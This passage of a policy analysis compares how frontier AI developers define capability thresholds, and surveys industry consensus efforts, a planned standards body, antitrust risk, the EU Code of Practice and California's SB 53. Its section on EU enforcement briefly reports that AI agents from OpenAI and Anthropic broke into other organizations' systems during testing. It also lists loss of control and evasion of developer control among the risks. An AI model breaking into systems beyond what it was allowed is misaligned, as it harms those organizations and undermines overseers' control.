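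If Anthropic cannot establish what its rivals are doing, its commitment to delay does not take effect, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too. OpenAI's normal requirements continue to apply if it cannot establish that a rival's safeguards are weaker. Better information about rivals could therefore make Anthropic more cautious and allow OpenAI to be less cautious.

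The security a developer needs also depends on its rivals. At its thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest likely thieves not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies in such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another. But the regime would need a way to confirm that its members were protecting their models adequately, which the present labels do not provide.

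### Reasons to let definitions differ

The best argument for separate definitions is that the science is young and the early definitions have often been wrong. If the whole industry had adopted Anthropic's thresholds in September 2023, every company would have needed ASL-3 protections for a model able to survive and copy itself without help, a requirement that Anthropic dropped when it revised its policy thirteen months later. In the same revision, Anthropic removed a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing rules because the science was not mature enough to support an exact figure.

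Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed flat. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One company can make such a correction in a few months, but a dozen competitors would probably take much longer to agree on it.

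Numerical limits can also mean different things at different developers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on training based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. He expected major new abilities when log-perplexity, roughly a model's average error per token, reached about 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their error per token.

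In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 84. One splits the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.84. The other splits it into 120 and scores 0.70, which puts it inside Pachocki's range. A fixed limit would stop the second model but not the first, although they are equally good. Measuring the error per word or per character would remove this distortion, and Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

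Defenders of differing terms also argue that they let companies experiment. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Naver, for example, promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. A single template written by the largest developers in 2023 might have left out some of these ideas. But the benefit has been limited so far because companies have copied little from each other. The best framework scored 34%, while combining the best passages from all the frameworks would have earned 54%. Smaller companies may also find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

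Companies also offer different products. A start-up that builds coding models has less reason to test for help with weapons than a company with a general chatbot, and a developer that releases its weights cannot rely on filters. These are good reasons to monitor different risks and use different safeguards, but weaker reasons to measure the same ability in different ways. Two companies could use the same test for help with biological weapons and then protect their models differently because only one releases its weights.

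### The race to the bottom

The main argument against differing terms is that they can weaken safety through competition. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one, release its model sooner, and still claim to meet safety commitments similar to its competitors'. The competitors then come under pressure to loosen their own thresholds, and the customers and governments that might have rewarded a stricter company cannot see the difference.

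The proposed harmonization would set a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Each company could still adopt stricter rules, which leaves a good deal of room for experiment. This answers the objection that one definition would suit nobody, as long as the minimum is sound. If it is badly chosen, every company could miss the same danger, and stricter companies might relax their rules to match the minimum because it has official approval.

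There is some evidence that commitments have loosened. OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one that September. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

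The sequence is consistent with a race to the bottom but does not prove one. The three companies may have reached the same conclusion separately because they faced the same competition and practical limits. They have also sometimes gone beyond their written commitments. In 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from the public although its scaling policy did not require it, and OpenAI accepted heavy monitoring costs.

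Comparable thresholds would not necessarily stop a race among developers. If OpenAI could easily confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker, it could more easily use the clause that lets it relax its own. This is a strong reason to combine a shared measurement with a minimum that no company may go below. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcing such a minimum would take an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

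Anthropic takes a position between the two camps. It wants each developer to argue for the safety of its own systems, without a fixed list of controls. But it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries align their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Companies could then keep their own labels, as long as outsiders judged the evidence behind them by the same standard.

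## What has industry agreed on?

Six of the largest developers agree on the main dangers a safety framework should cover, and they describe one biological threshold in similar terms. They have not agreed on how much help from a model is too much, which tests to use, or what to call a model that crosses a threshold. They reached most of their agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that published its main papers on thresholds between February 2025 and February 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was also working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body, which might go further.

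### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement, and it still had those six members in February 2026.

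The Frontier Model Forum is a small non-profit. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, and its board had one executive from each member company. Its tasks, which do not include enforcement, are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research on AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information.

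The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page says that a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of frontier models, have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. Members can choose their own risk thresholds and what to call them.

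Half of the twelve companies in METR's survey of safety frameworks are not members of the Forum: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Neither are the Chinese developers, including Zhipu.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments. An industry consensus reported by the Forum is mostly a consensus of six American companies, though the Forum also consults outside experts.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". This could help members whose policies depend partly on what their rivals' models can do. But in describing the agreement, the Forum does not mention sharing information about how well each company guards its model weights, which is one of the things a member would most need to know about a rival.

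### What the early papers left to members

The first paper about frameworks in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list is a November 2024 brief on the components a framework should have. In a later report, the Forum restated the main ones: a developer identifies the key risks, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, adds safeguards when a model crosses one, and puts someone in charge of the process. Members share this outline, but each fills in the details for itself.

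In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared four types of threshold, based on computing power, risk, capability and outcomes. It judged capability thresholds an effective compromise but did not propose a common threshold of any type. It also left open how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and how to use several types together.

The March 2025 brief addressed another obstacle to comparison, the secrecy around biological tests. It presented the Forum members' preliminary thinking on sorting test information into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. The Forum wanted more openness but worried that published details could help attackers or draw their attention to a promising method. These are sound reasons for some secrecy, but they mean that outsiders may never be able to fully compare two companies' biological tests from public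 documents alone, and that a trusted group with access to both sets would have to do it.

### One biological threshold in six versions

Frontier Model Forum members came closest to a shared threshold in the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025). The Forum concluded that their frameworks typically contain "slight variations" on one core threshold. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

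The table gives the members' versions as they stood in May 2025. Most also cover chemical weapons, and some cover radiological and nuclear ones.

| Member and label | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Critical Capability Threshold | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably make and use a weapon | Publicly available research and tools |
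| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Obtain, make or use a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | An actor with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause mass casualties | No baseline stated |
| Meta, an outcome with no level of its own | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other companies' leading models |
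| Microsoft, High or Critical | People with a scientific education (High) or with little skill (Critical) | Develop and deliver a known weapon | Tools and information available now |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |

All six companies are worried about the same thing, which is progress for an industry that had been writing frameworks for less than two years. But they give it different labels. The Forum added to the confusion by writing that such a model crosses "a critical biosafety threshold", because OpenAI labels that model High rather than Critical.

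The variations are also large enough that two members can put the same model on different sides of the threshold, either because one uses a fixed baseline and the other a moving one, or because they differ on how much help the model must provide. The Forum acknowledged that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave each developer to use its own judgment, which makes companies' safety benchmarks harder to compare. It suggested that it might be useful for members to agree on what "significant" means. Nine months later, it repeated this suggestion word for word in its report on cyber thresholds.

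The members did not settle what evidence a developer needs either. The Forum lists five abilities that would strongly suggest a model has reached the threshold:

- expert-level scientific reasoning about new or known biological threats
- help with getting materials and equipment
- help with designing the weapon, for example by fixing faulty laboratory procedures
- help with releasing it
- biological research that the model carries out by itself

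The developer is supposed to weigh all five signs together, and the Forum says it is still unclear which combination is enough. Suppose a model reasons like an expert and is very good at fixing laboratory procedures, but gives little help with materials or release. One member could follow the Forum's advice and decide that two strong signs put the model past the threshold, while another could follow the same advice and wait for four.

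The agreement described in the brief is also limited. The Forum wanted developers to use the threshold mainly to decide whether they need more risk assessment or stronger safeguards, because knowledge alone does not give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. It found full agreement only on the threshold for low-skilled attackers. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had further thresholds, such as one for experts making new weapons, but the Forum left those for later work.

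Two members have since rewritten their versions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed its wording from an actor with few resources to "low to medium resourced actors", and from mass casualties to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons in February 2026, and its current threshold for known weapons no longer names a baseline year. Both companies still describe the danger set out in the Forum's brief, so the agreement has survived in broad terms. But the Forum had written that a baseline is necessary for measuring how much risk a model adds, and Anthropic's wording on the baseline is now less precise than when the Forum announced the consensus.

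### Two types of threshold

The June 2025 report, by the Frontier Model Forum, tried to fit the members' different terms into one scheme. It divided thresholds into two types, which a developer applies one after the other:

- **Enabling capability thresholds** are abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards.
- **Acceptable development or deployment thresholds** are the criteria for deciding whether a model with such an ability is safe enough to release, or to train further, once the safeguards are in place.

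The Forum classified Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds and OpenAI's capability thresholds as enabling thresholds, and Meta's Moderate, High and Critical as thresholds for acceptable deployment. This clears up a major confusion between the labels, because it shows that OpenAI assigns "Critical" before it considers safeguards and Meta assigns it afterwards.

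OpenAI fits the scheme best. Astra crossed an enabling threshold when OpenAI designated it Critical in cybersecurity, and it met the deployment criterion when OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. But the scheme obscures some important differences. High and Critical are both enabling thresholds, although only Critical can stop development. OpenAI's deployment criterion is also a judgment by the company's leaders, with no stated limit on risk, so calling it a threshold makes it sound firmer than it is.

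Meta's risk levels fit too, although they do not simply divide models into acceptable and unacceptable, because a model rated High can go to a small research team while Meta works on safeguards. It is harder to classify the outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected company network. In its early 2025 briefs, the Forum treated outcome thresholds as an alternative to capability thresholds. Its June report used "outcome-focused thresholds" as another name for thresholds of acceptable deployment. In February 2026, it put Meta's cyber outcomes in the same table as the other members' capability thresholds. A reader could conclude from the 2026 table alone that Meta's outcomes serve the same purpose as OpenAI's High, and from the June report alone that they apply later, after safeguards.

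Anthropic's terms are the hardest to classify. In June 2025 its capability thresholds were enabling thresholds, and the Forum matched its deployment criterion with the "Safeguards Assessment" that Anthropic then required. "ASL-3", the Anthropic label that outsiders know best, belonged to neither type because it names the safeguards themselves.

The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework made it fit the scheme even less well. The scheme assumes that every framework has a fixed criterion for acceptable deployment, but Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. A Claude model can therefore cross an enabling threshold without having to meet such a criterion.

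The Forum's members do not seem to have adopted the terms. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks since June 2025, and neither renamed its levels to match. Google DeepMind kept "Critical Capability Level" and added "Tracked Capability Level" beneath it. Anthropic calls its weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. OpenAI still uses the definitions in a framework it published two months before the Forum's report.

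The Forum's terms also varied. In the summary of its June report, it wrote "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", but in the main text it wrote "acceptable development or deployment thresholds". It used "enabling capability thresholds" again in 2026, but sorted its members' cyber thresholds by "Capability" and "Outcome". The two types help readers compare the frameworks, and a regulator could adopt them, but they have not become a shared vocabulary.

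### A looser consensus on cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum announced a similar agreement on cybersecurity on 13 February 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which identifies two core thresholds. A model crosses the non-expert threshold if it significantly helps people with limited skills carry out sophisticated attacks, and the autonomy threshold if it can carry out a whole attack without human help.

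The members' own wording, which the Forum printed in a table, supports this less well than it does in biology. Only Microsoft explicitly mentions low-skilled attackers, and Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor". OpenAI's thresholds concern automation. Two of Meta's three outcomes are automated attacks, and the third is large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions neither low-skilled attackers nor automation.

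Anthropic's entry in the table came from a passage on cyber operations in its scaling policy, which Anthropic removed eleven days after the Forum published its report. Going by the documents the Forum compared, the consensus has since covered one fewer member.

Members also measure cyber ability in different ways. The Forum listed nine public benchmarks that members cite in their reports, and noted that the list was incomplete. Seven of the nine were each cited by only one member, and none was cited by all six. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was the most widely used of the specialized cyber tests, with three members using it. Companies also give their models different tools and instructions during tests, which the Forum acknowledged makes results hard to compare even when the exercises are the same.

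The Forum proposed that developers use computing power as a first filter, then test a new model against a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially. If all members used the same reference model and tests, their results would be on one scale, so they could be compared. However, the Forum did not say which model to use. If each company used its own previous model, the tests would measure how fast that company was improving but not how it compared with the others.

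Between late February and the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum turned mostly to other subjects, including the security of AI agents, incident reporting and tests in several languages, and its list of papers shows no new title on thresholds. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page gives "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" as an aim, but its papers on thresholds describe common practice and suggest improvements without setting a protocol that members have promised to follow.

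### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had each published a plan for regulating the most advanced models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted outsiders to test these models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies comply and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. They disagreed about the government's role. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release.

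Hassabis proposed modelling an AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need to hire leading technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called for coordination that month.

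Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

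That last detail comes from 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of the same report. It lists four planned tasks for SAFA:

- supporting tests by third parties before developers release their models
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- clarifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
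- certifying independent auditors

Common capability thresholds are not on this list, but two parts of the plan come close to them. The first is guidance on carrying out the developers' voluntary commitments. Safety frameworks are the main product of those commitments, so the guidance could easily extend to thresholds and the evidence for them. The second is SAFA's role in writing the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, which would give all its members the same criteria for testing. Developers could still use different labels, such as OpenAI's High and Anthropic's ASL-3, but the same outside test would apply to their models, and reviewers could compare the results.

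The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add more. The group was still considering candidates for leadership roles, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, as chief executive or chair, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. The companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch, leadership or membership rules by early December 2026.

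### Self-regulation and the companies left out

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. SAFA's likely scope gives his objection some support. Meta and many developers of open models would not be in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who would have little part in writing them.

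The absence of these companies is a safety problem as well as a question of fairness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish some of the most detailed thresholds. A common minimum among them would not cover a model from a company with vague thresholds or none, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The new body would also start with fewer companies than the Forum, which includes Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as well as those three.

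Critics also doubt that companies can police themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations mainly to answer public concern. The Forum's record gives this worry some support, since its members still had no common meaning for "significant" after more than a year of work on thresholds.

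The comparison with FINRA is also weaker than it sounds. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. American law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A body without government oversight would lack this legal backing. A developer that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave, unless customers, insurers or investors made membership worth keeping. Stan notes that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

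Still, a voluntary body could do useful work while legislation is stalled. Shared tests, incident rules and qualified auditors would make the current labels easier to check, and none of them requires the power to fine anyone. The three companies could start with their own models, since they already have the data.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors take a legal risk when they set rules together. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts usually judge joint technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat a plain agreement to limit output much more harshly.

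On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

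The legal risk depends largely on what the companies want to agree on. A shared definition of "significant uplift", or a common test for it, looks like an ordinary technical standard, because each company could use it and still decide for itself when to release a model. A common minimum threshold that requires every member to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready is closer to a limit on output, since it keeps products off the market. Such a threshold would do the most to stop a race to the bottom, but it also carries the greater legal risk. The risk probably grows if the companies that write the standard exclude their competitors.

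Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for shared terms and tests, where companies mainly need reassurance that ordinary standard-setting is lawful. It would be less reassuring to companies that wanted to promise each other a delay, because it does not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

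The lawsuit could also affect commitments that a company writes alone. Anthropic's scaling policy provides for delays that depend partly on what its competitors do. A published policy is not an agreement, and Anthropic has good safety reasons for the condition. But the subscribers' case also relies on public statements. If a court accepted their argument, developers might become more reluctant to publish promises to slow down if others do.

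## Do laws, codes of practice and standards supply shared terms?

The European Union, California and New York now have rules that name many of the same dangers, and the two American states use the same figure for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Each requires developers to write their own thresholds and holds them to what they wrote, without setting a common level of AI capability at which they must act. International standards offer an established vocabulary for risk, but developers mostly do not use it.

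### Four common risks in the EU Code

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce the risks but gives little detail. Independent experts supplied more in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter applies only to these providers. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show that it obeys the law by following the Code.

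The chapter lists four risks that every signatory has to examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

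Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. Automated AI research appears among the abilities that can create systemic risk and as one way for people to lose control, but it has no entry of its own.

Google DeepMind's framework covers all four risks in some form. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for manipulation. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves out manipulation, cyberattacks carried out by people, and radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the Code have to cover these risks somewhere, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a second document for legal purposes.

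The list specifies the subjects but not the amounts. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could have. Its glossary defines "including" and "process" but not "significantly", which the members of the Frontier Model Forum had also left undefined.

### How a developer's thresholds become EU tiers

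For each of the four risks, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must describe what a model can do, though they may also take account of its tendencies or risk estimates. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory then describes the safeguards each tier requires and explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to add a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or its safeguards fail.

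The developers' existing terms fit into different parts of this scheme:

| What the Code requires | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers based on ability | High and Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 | Critical Capability Levels |
| Safeguards for each tier | Its security and misuse safeguards | ASL-3 protections | Recommended security levels and misuse safeguards |
| A way to decide whether the risk is acceptable | Leaders judge whether safeguards sufficiently reduce severe harm | An argument that the risk is low | A safety case that an internal body approves |

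A tier has to describe an ability, so ASL-3, which refers to protections, cannot be one. xAI's limit on how many restricted questions a system may answer would also need rewriting, because it measures refusals.

Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Read literally, the Code's rule that one tier must lie above the model requires OpenAI to define a higher level. Google DeepMind will have the same problem in any domain with only one Critical Capability Level once a model reaches it. The rule makes sense, since a scale is of little use once every model is at the top, but it means that the top tier at one company may correspond to a middle tier at another.

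Each company decides how much risk it will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Code still limits this freedom because companies must fix their criteria in advance and cannot adjust them to suit a particular release. However, a company may revise its framework later if it records what it changed and why.

Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The measure makes no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic, a signatory, dropped a similar promise from its scaling policy in February 2026. Anthropic can hold both positions because it writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but a European regulator could reasonably ask how they fit together.

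Comparisons with other companies' models matter less in the Code than in the frameworks. A signatory can skip some steps for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", but only if it has enough information about the reference model, including its weights, to assess it fully. A rival's closed model therefore does not qualify. The main concession is that a company need not protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

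The EU texts also give these terms new meanings. The Code gives "critical" as an example of a score that a company might use for the probability and severity of a harm, whereas OpenAI uses the word to describe a model's abilities. Under the AI Act, a "high-risk" AI system is one with a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, so a model that OpenAI rates High is not automatically a high-risk system, and a high-risk system may run on a weak model.

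The numbers in the Code mostly concern procedure. It treats twenty business days as a suitable length for most tests, and companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The Code comes closer to a shared measure in security, where signatories must defend their model weights against outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This requirement closely follows a description in RAND's scale for model-weight security, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use.

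The Code could become more demanding without anyone rewriting it, because signatories must keep their frameworks at the "state of the art". The glossary places this beyond "best practice", meaning the methods that leading providers accept as best. If developers agreed on one test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could expect every signatory to use something at least as good. Until developers agree on such methods, "state of the art" has little definite meaning.

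### Who signed, and who sees the evidence

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Including xAI, the signatories cover seven of the twelve companies in METR's survey. Meta, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

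A company that does not sign the Code of Practice still has to obey the AI Act if it offers a model in the EU. It has to show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations, and it gives up the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that signatories get, although signing does not prove compliance. Meta's outcome thresholds do not match the Code's definition of a tier. They may therefore still be lawful in the EU, but Meta would have to persuade the AI Office of that.

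The AI Office sees far more than the public does. Signatories must give it their unredacted framework and a report on each model before release. The report must include all relevant test results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The AI Office could therefore compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology results and see both kinds of risk for each model, which outsiders cannot do from the system cards.

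The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Confidentiality rules also bind the AI Office. The Code therefore lets one regulator make comparisons but does not make the labels clearer to customers, researchers or other governments.

### Enforcement since August 2026

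On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission had already been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year, and it still prefers to start with those, according to its AI Act help page. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. An implementing regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out how the Commission can test a model itself and appoint independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If the Commission used this power to run the same tests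 on several companies' models, it would have a shared measurement that none of the companies had designed.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These subjects bear on whether safeguards work, but Virkkunen did not mention where companies set their thresholds.

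Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how the incidents had changed the companies' risk assessments and safety practices.

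Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The dispute also matters for thresholds, since some of the most important, such as OpenAI's Critical, apply during development. If the exemption covers testing, the AI Office may be able to enforce a threshold when a company releases a model, but not while the company is training it or using it internally for research.

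Three civil society groups object in an open letter to EU leaders, also described by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about their own models. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including test results. The Commission has the legal power to do this, but the groups are right that the power achieves little without staff and equipment. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer over these duties by early December 2026.

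### California: a definition of catastrophe and a duty to keep promises

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

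The figures are much lower than those in the developers' own frameworks. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage could be a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI counts as severe harm. A developer that wants one document to comply with the law and serve as its own framework would have to base its thresholds on the smaller harm.

The single-incident rule narrows the definition. Suppose criminals use a model to commit 1,000 thefts of $2 million each. The total loss is $2 billion, but each theft is far below $1 billion, so the risk is probably not catastrophic in the legal sense. Anterola and colleagues point out that the rule makes the statutory figure hard to compare with estimates of cyber harm, which usually add up losses over a year. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold could count the thefts together, because it refers to expected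 harm.

The law also contains a rule about baselines that developers' frameworks could have used. It excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, the kind of general model that underlies a chatbot. A developer therefore cannot discount a risk because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. So, at least for information, California rules out the moving baseline that Microsoft and Meta use. The rule does not extend to other kinds of help, such as an AI agent that carries out part of an attack.

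The state's definition of catastrophe is not a capability threshold, because it specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, beyond "foreseeable and material". Using this definition, one developer might think that a model with a one in 10,000 chance of enabling such an incident needs stronger safeguards, and another might wait until the chance was one in 100.

The law lets companies define their own thresholds. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change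 within 30 days. No such duty existed when Google DeepMind removed numerical benchmarks from its cyber thresholds in September 2025.

California can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a developer that breaks its own framework, though only the state's attorney general can bring the case. This makes voluntary promises legally enforceable. But a company with a precise, strict threshold runs a greater risk of violating it than a company with a vague one, so the penalty may encourage vagueness. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this somewhat, but it does not help when a threshold is honestly stated and far too high.

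Anthropic's best-known commitments, including those attached to ASL-3, are in its scaling policy and not in the separate framework it wrote for California's SB 53, so breaking one of these commitments would not necessarily break that law.

Outsiders can read the published framework and the report that comes with each new model. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. SB 53 does not require an independent audit or give the state the right to test a model. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

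### New York, and the federal threat to state laws

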